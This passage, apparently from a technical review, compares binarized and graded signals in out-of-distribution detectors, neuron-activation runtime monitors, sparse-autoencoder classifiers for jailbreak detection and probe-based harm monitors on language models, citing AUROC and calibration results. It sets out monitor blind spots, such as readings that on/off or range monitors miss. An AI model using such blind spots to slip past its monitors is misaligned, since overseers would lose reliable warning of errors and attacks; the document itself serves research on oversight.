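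One result from Khan and T measures the cost of an on/off signal more directly. They asked each model every question twice, with the options in a different order the second time, and used the second run to predict whether the first answer was wrong. The graded version of this signal is the probability that the second run gave to options other than the first answer. The on/off version records only whether the answer changed:

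| Signal used to detect wrong answers | AUROC, 0.6B model | AUROC, 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Second run, graded | 0.732 | 0.809 |
| Second run, on/off | 0.657 | 0.705 |
| Entropy of the first run alone | 0.682 | 0.767 |

The second run detected errors better than the first run's entropy when used in graded form, but worse when reduced to a yes or no. Computing the entropy requires no extra computation beyond the first run.

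## Detectors and monitors built from on/off activations

Khan and T binarized their detector's final score by reducing their error signal to a yes or no. Engineers can instead binarize a detector's inputs and leave its score graded, because a weighted sum of many 0s and 1s can take many values.

Most tests of binarized inputs come from image networks, especially work on *out-of-distribution detection*, which tries to spot inputs unlike the training data. A classifier trained on 1,000 kinds of object assigns one of those kinds to every picture, even pictures of something else, so an overseer needs a separate warning when a picture is unfamiliar.

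### Keeping only the strongest units

A standard warning signal is the energy score, which combines the logits z_i of all the classes:

$$S = \ln \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give a score of 10.0, while logits of 3, 2 and 1 give 3.4. Familiar pictures tend to score higher, so a low score suggests that a picture may be unfamiliar.

Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that this score works better after they delete most of the activations that feed the last layer. Their method, activation shaping (ASH), finds a chosen percentile of one picture's activations and sets everything below it to zero. Its versions treat the survivors differently. Here is each one applied to activations of 5, 3, 1 and 1, with half of them removed:

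| Version | What happens to the survivors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ASH-P | Nothing | 5, 3, 0, 0 |
| ASH-S | Multiply by e^(total before ÷ total after) | 17.5, 10.5, 0, 0 |
| ASH-B | Set each to total before ÷ number of survivors | 5, 5, 0, 0 |
| ASH-RAND | Set each to a random value from 0 to 10 | for example 2, 7, 0, 0 |

The next table gives the AUROC, followed by the share of unfamiliar pictures that the detector misses when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. The ImageNet figures are for ResNet-50, a common image classifier:

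| Version | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 0.862, 58.4% | 0.946, 26.6% | 0.812, 68.5% |
| ASH-P | 0.890, 50.3% | 0.952, 23.5% | 0.827, 64.5% |
| ASH-S | 0.951, 22.8% | 0.966, 15.1% | 0.900, 41.4% |
| ASH-B | 0.951, 22.7% | 0.960, 20.2% | 0.880, 48.7% |
| ASH-RAND | 0.908, 45.4% | – | – |

The binarized version, ASH-B, did as well as the best graded version on ImageNet and somewhat worse on the two CIFAR datasets. It beat the unmodified energy score on all three datasets. On MobileNet, a smaller ImageNet classifier, ASH-B did better than the graded ASH-S, with an AUROC of 0.921 against 0.910.

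The detector's score stays graded because it adds up many units. ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations at this point, and ASH-B kept about 717 of them on ImageNet. Each of the 1,000 logits is a weighted sum of the kept activations, so keeping a different set gives a different score.

ASH-B also keeps one graded number, the constant shared by all surviving units. Because the same number of units survives for every picture, this constant is proportional to the picture's total activation. ASH-RAND removes even that and still beat the energy score. The network also still classified 72.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76.1% before any change. Knowing which units are among the strongest is evidently very useful by itself. The random values probably do so little harm because their errors partly cancel in a sum over hundreds of units. With only about 205 survivors, the errors cancel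 less, and the AUROC of ASH-RAND fell to 0.879.

An ordinary on/off neuron has a fixed threshold, whereas ASH-B ranks each picture's activations afresh, so a unit with a value of 2 can be on for one picture and off for another. Djurisic and colleagues also tried cutoffs calculated once from the training data. With these, the best AUROC was 0.906 for ASH-B and 0.895 for the graded ASH-S. The fixed cutoffs lowered performance here, and keeping the exact strengths of the remaining activations did not prevent the drop.

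Pruning is essential to ASH-B. If ASH-B prunes nothing, it sets every activation to c, the picture's average activation. Each class's logit is then c times the sum of that class's weights, plus a constant, so the picture affects the answer only through c. Djurisic and colleagues report that this completely destroys the network's ability to classify. Accuracy recovered as they pruned more and peaked when they removed 80% to 90% of the activations.

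### When pruning or scaling helps

ASH-B did less well in later tests. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) compared it with several related methods, including SCALE, which multiplies all the activations by the same factor as ASH-S but prunes none.

Whether pruning or scaling helps depends on how much of a picture's total activation is in its strongest units. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar pictures both have a total activation of 100, with 80 in the strongest units for familiar pictures and 60 for unfamiliar ones. Pruning leaves 80 and 60, which separates the two groups. Scaling multiplies the activations of familiar pictures by e^(100/80), or 3.5, and those of unfamiliar pictures by e^(100/60), or 5.3. This raises the unfamiliar pictures more, when the detector needs the familiar ones to score higher. If the shares were reversed,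 scaling would help and pruning would hurt.

Guglielmo and Masana measured these shares on four standard benchmarks. In three of them, familiar pictures had the more concentrated activations over a broad range of cutoffs, which favours pruning. However, their own detection results don't follow this neatly. After tuning, scaling alone beat pruning alone on three of the four benchmarks, which are the first four rows here:

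| Familiar data and network | Energy alone | ASH-P | ASH-B | ASH-S | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.775 | 0.829 | 0.852 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.798 | 0.815 | 0.813 | 0.821 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 0.875 | 0.880 | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.888 | 0.897 | 0.904 | 0.866 |
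| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0.724 | 0.223 | 0.526 | 0.227 | 0.686 | 0.815 |

The researchers stress that the result is very sensitive to the cutoff. Engineers usually tune the cutoff on a sample of unfamiliar pictures, but an overseer may not have a sample that resembles the inputs that will appear later.

On the newer benchmark's CIFAR-10 test, ASH-B did much worse than the plain energy score, although it had done better in the original experiments. The original experiments used a different network, and the newer benchmark includes unfamiliar pictures that closely resemble the familiar ones. ASH-S, which keeps activations graded, also did worse than the energy score, so binarization explains only part of the drop.

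The last row is for a network whose activations can be negative. ASH was designed for rectified units, and here it removes all the negative values along with the weak positive ones. The graded versions again failed despite keeping exact strengths, ranking most unfamiliar pictures above familiar ones, while ASH-B was close to chance.

Guglielmo and Masana's method, RAS, falls between on/off and graded activations. It sorts a picture's activations and replaces the largest with the average largest value in familiar pictures, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. Every picture ends up with the same list of values, assigned to different units, so the method keeps each unit's rank but discards its exact strength. RAS beat the plain energy score in all eight combinations of data and network in the paper's main comparison. The order of the activations seems to matter more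 for this task than their exact size.

None of these experiments measures calibration, and an energy score isn't a probability.

### Monitors that store on/off patterns

Unlike ASH, which changes activations on their way to the network's last layer, a *runtime monitor* only checks whether the network's internal state resembles any from training. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built one from on/off patterns. For each class, they recorded which rectified linear units in a late layer were above zero when the trained network correctly classified a training picture. In use, the monitor compares a new picture's pattern with those stored for the predicted class. It warns if the number of units that differ, called the *Hamming distance*, is more than γ for every stored pattern, where γ is a tolerance the engineer sets.

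For a classifier of handwritten digits, Cheng and colleagues monitored 40 units and reported how often the monitor warned at tolerances of 0, 1 and 2. Their percentages imply these counts for the 10,000 test pictures:

| Units that differ from the nearest stored pattern | Pictures | Classifier errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,234 | 37 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 565 | 38 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 141 | 25 | 17.7% |
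| 3 or more | 60 | 19 | 31.7% |

The monitor reads only 0s and 1s, but the distance is still a useful graded score. The error rate rises with each step up in distance, and anyone with this table can convert a distance into a probability of error, at least for pictures from the same source.

Much of this value disappears if the monitor passes on only its warning, without the distance. At a tolerance of 0, it warns about all 766 pictures in the last three rows, and 10.7% of those pictures are errors. An overseer with time to check 201 pictures would catch 44 errors by starting with the largest distances. If the warnings all looked alike, the overseer would have to choose 201 of the 766 at random and would catch about 22. The invented example of four groups of requests showed the same loss, but the errors here are real. AUROC is only slightly higher for the distance (0.82) than for the warning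 (0.81) because nearly all the pictures are in the first row.

The same paper reports that a monitor for stop signs was right more often, with 54.5% of its warnings at a tolerance of 3 given for pictures the network got wrong. But this figure is very uncertain, because the reported percentages fit a test of 240 pictures in which only six of 11 warnings were correct.

On/off patterns ignore how strongly a unit fires. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, instead store the lowest and highest value that each unit reached in training, and warn when a new value falls outside that range. The two kinds of monitor have different blind spots. Suppose that units A and B each ranged from 0 to 5 in training but were never on together:

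| New reading | On/off monitor | Range monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A = 4, B = 0 | No warning | No warning |
| A = 40, B = 0 | No warning | Warning |
| A = 4, B = 4 | Warning | No warning |

Henzinger and colleagues reduce the second blind spot by sorting each class's training pictures into clusters and storing separate ranges for each cluster. If one cluster held the pictures with A on and another held those with B on, the last reading would fall outside both clusters' ranges.

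The range monitor was also faster. On the handwritten digits, it took 8 seconds to build, not counting the clustering, and 2 seconds to check 10,000 pictures while watching four layers. The on/off monitor took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check the pictures while watching one layer, and it ran out of memory on a layer of 84 units. These problems come from storing the patterns as one large logical formula, as Cheng and colleagues do. Other ways of storing 0s and 1s avoid them.

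A range monitor can also give a graded score by measuring how far its ranges would have to stretch to include the new reading. On digits with five known and five unknown classes, stretching the ranges by 9% removed all the false alarms. The network's own output was less helpful. Henzinger and colleagues plotted the softmax probabilities of a clothing classifier and found that the output had saturated, with most probabilities at or near 0 and 1 for an unknown kind of clothing as well as for known ones. They therefore had to use thresholds as high as 0.9 and 0.99 to reject anything unfamiliar.

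Engineers can give an on/off monitor more detail by changing the threshold or adding levels. The threshold needn't be zero, and *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) mentions a unit's average value in training as an alternative. Adding levels is harder because, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out, the Hamming distance (the number of digits in which two codes differ) then loses its physical meaning. If four levels have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, the two middle levels differ in both digits, although they are neighbours. Giving each threshold its own bit would solve this. The codes would then be 000, 001, 011 and 111, and the Hamming distance would equal the number of levels apart, but each unit would need three bits instead of two.

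On/off patterns can compete with graded methods on larger networks. *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (Olber, Radlak and colleagues, 2022) tests a method that reduces each channel of an image network to its strongest value. A channel is a group of units that respond to the same feature in different places. The method sets the strongest channels to 1 and the rest to 0, then scores a picture by the Hamming distance between its pattern and the nearest training pattern. Over 308 combinations of datasets, its average AUROC on VGG-16 was 0.914, compared with 0.884 for the best graded method, which measures distances between exact activations. On ResNet-50, the binary patterns and the best graded method were nearly level, at 0.857 and 0.856. The binary check took 8 to 15 milliseconds per picture.

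ASH-B averaged 0.694 on VGG-16 in the same tests, far below its original ImageNet result. Both methods binarize, so a detector's performance can depend more on how it uses the 0s and 1s than on whether it binarizes at all.

*Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) uses graded values, combining the strength of each unit's output with the unit's influence on the network's decision. This measure beat 21 earlier methods on three benchmarks. Because it includes influence as well as strength, its success doesn't show how much grading alone contributes.

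### Classifying and explaining with 0s and 1s

Researchers can run a similar test on language models by binarizing the features of a trained sparse autoencoder and feeding them to a classifier. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemma 2 models to detect jailbreaks and toxic comments, among other tasks. They added up each feature's strength over all the tokens in a text, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on the result. Like the sparse coders with built-in on/off features, this method discards strengths, but the classifier still outputs a graded probability.

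Binarizing all the features matched the best results from keeping graded values for only the 20 or 50 strongest features at each token. Binarizing only those strongest features could make the results worse. It may take many features to make up for the lost strengths, as the theory of many on/off units would suggest.

Gallifant and colleagues conclude that their features outperform the model's own internal values, but their detailed results on toxic comments are closer to a tie. Across two models and three layers, with the comments in their original languages, the features had the higher F1 score in three of six comparisons and the internal values in the other three, with a gap of at most 0.014. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using features, because the classifier on internal values used only the last token, while the features covered the whole text.

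The threshold also applies to each feature's total activation over the text. A feature that fires once with a strength of 6 becomes a 1, and so does a feature that fires at 0.01 on each of 200 tokens. The classifier therefore can't distinguish strong activation in one place from weak activation throughout a long text.

In another experiment, binarized features from a 2-billion-parameter model were about as good as a 9-billion-parameter model's own features at predicting whether the larger model would answer a question correctly. F1 scores were above 0.8 when the question came with the right background text, and dropped by about 20% when the researchers removed or swapped that text. An overseer could use such predictions to decide which answers to check, but the paper doesn't report how well the predicted probabilities match how often the larger model is correct.

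On/off values can also support explanations of image models. The thesis *Binarized activations for post-hoc interpretability and representation analysis in deep neural networks* argues that exact activation strengths mix up whether a unit takes part with how strongly it fires. It introduces Quant-CAM, a method that uses binarized activations to mark the parts of a picture that mattered to the network's answer. One test of such a method deletes the marked parts and tracks how the network's confidence changes, and another adds them back. On ResNet-50, Quant-CAM scored 8% better than an established method, Score-CAM, on the first test and 2% better on the second, and it took minutes rather than hours. Binarizing also shrank the stored activations by a factor of 60. These tests measure whether the method marks the right parts of the picture, but an explanation that does so may still not show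 how uncertain the network's answer was.

### Graded probes and their calibration

Probes on language models usually read graded activations and give graded scores, so they show what an overseer can expect without binarization. Their calibration varies a great deal. Oldfield and colleagues found their harm detector reasonably well calibrated whether it stopped after the plain weighted sum or after adding terms for groups of neurons. The extra terms also raised accuracy by almost 10% for some kinds of harm, such as requests for private information about a person. The probes that Mishra and colleagues trained on medical answers, by contrast, needed substantial correction before anyone could read their outputs as probabilities.

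A detector can become better at ranking while becoming worse at calibration. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tests ways to predict when a language model's answers to physics problems are sensitive to a shortcut. A monitor that combined the model's internal values with other signals, such as the entropy of its answer, had the highest AUROC, a measure of ranking. But it also had the highest expected calibration error, at 0.171, compared with 0.091 for a score fitted to entropy alone. The combined monitor is therefore the better choice for an overseer deciding which answers to check first, but its scores should be recalibrated before they are used as probabilities.

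These calibration figures are rough because the test used only 135 families of problems. With ten bins, each holds about 13 families, so chance alone would produce a gap of around 0.1 even for a perfectly calibrated score. One monitor that read internal values had an ECE of 0.093, which is not meaningfully different from 0.091, but an ECE of 0.171 probably reflects real miscalibration.

Graded access to a model's internals may also tell an overseer little that simpler methods would miss. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares 38 ways of reading activations on 15 models. When simple probes read the user's instruction, they only matched a text classifier trained on the same examples, and they caught fewer harmful requests than the model refused. Monitors did better when they read the formatting tokens just before the reply, where the model's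 decision may already have formed.

The study compares the monitors with the model's behaviour at the same false-alarm rate. This makes the comparison fair, since any detector can catch more by raising more alarms. With graded scores, researchers can move each monitor's threshold until the rates match. An on/off monitor has a single false-alarm rate that they can't adjust.

### The cost of a yes-or-no output

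On the evidence so far, binarizing a detector's final score usually hurts an overseer more than binarizing its inputs. In the original ASH experiments, the version with on/off inputs, ASH-B, lost at most 0.02 in AUROC compared with the best graded version. In later tests, the losses were equally small on three of the four standard benchmarks, but ASH-B scored 0.12 lower on CIFAR-10 and 0.16 lower on EfficientNet, another ImageNet classifier. In both cases, every version of ASH did worse than the plain energy score. The on/off patterns that Olber and colleagues used did at least as well as the graded alternatives. When the output was binarized instead, the digit monitor's overseer found half as many errors for the same effort, and Khan and T's error signal lost about 0.1 in AUROC on the larger model.

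The two kinds of test used different tasks, which weakens the comparison. The tests on inputs mostly involve detecting unfamiliar pictures, and many units can provide evidence of unfamiliarity. If a detector depended on a single unit, binarizing that unit would stop the detector from showing how strong its evidence was, because its output would be practically the same as its input.

An on/off output does little harm if the overseer only needs one fixed decision. Olber and colleagues tried two ways of combining nine layers of a network. One added up the distances from all the layers, and the other took a majority vote on whether the input was "familiar" or "unfamiliar". The vote was right slightly more often on VGG-16 (83.3% against 82.2%) and slightly less often on ResNet-50 (77.5% against 79.2%). But the researchers could not calculate an AUROC for the majority vote, since its output has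 no threshold to move. Reporting the number of "unfamiliar" votes would have restored some gradation, with ten possible values from zero to nine.

An adjustable threshold matters most when harms are rare. Suppose ASH-B, which has an AUROC of 0.951 on ImageNet, screens 100,000 pictures, of which one in 1,000 is unfamiliar. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures, it would produce about 77 correct warnings and 4,995 false ones, so only 1.5% of the warnings would be right. An overseer would want a much stricter threshold, and could set one because the energy score is graded even though the activations behind it are not. If the system had stored only the warnings, the overseer would have to check all 5,072 or pick among them at random.

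Kramár and colleagues pass cases that the Gemini probes find doubtful to a stronger classifier, which also requires a graded final score. If a probe output only 0 or 1, its score would not show which cases were doubtful. Rechecking every 1 would remove false alarms but miss any attack that the probe had marked 0. Rechecking the 0s as well would mean running the stronger classifier on everything, so the probe would save no computation.
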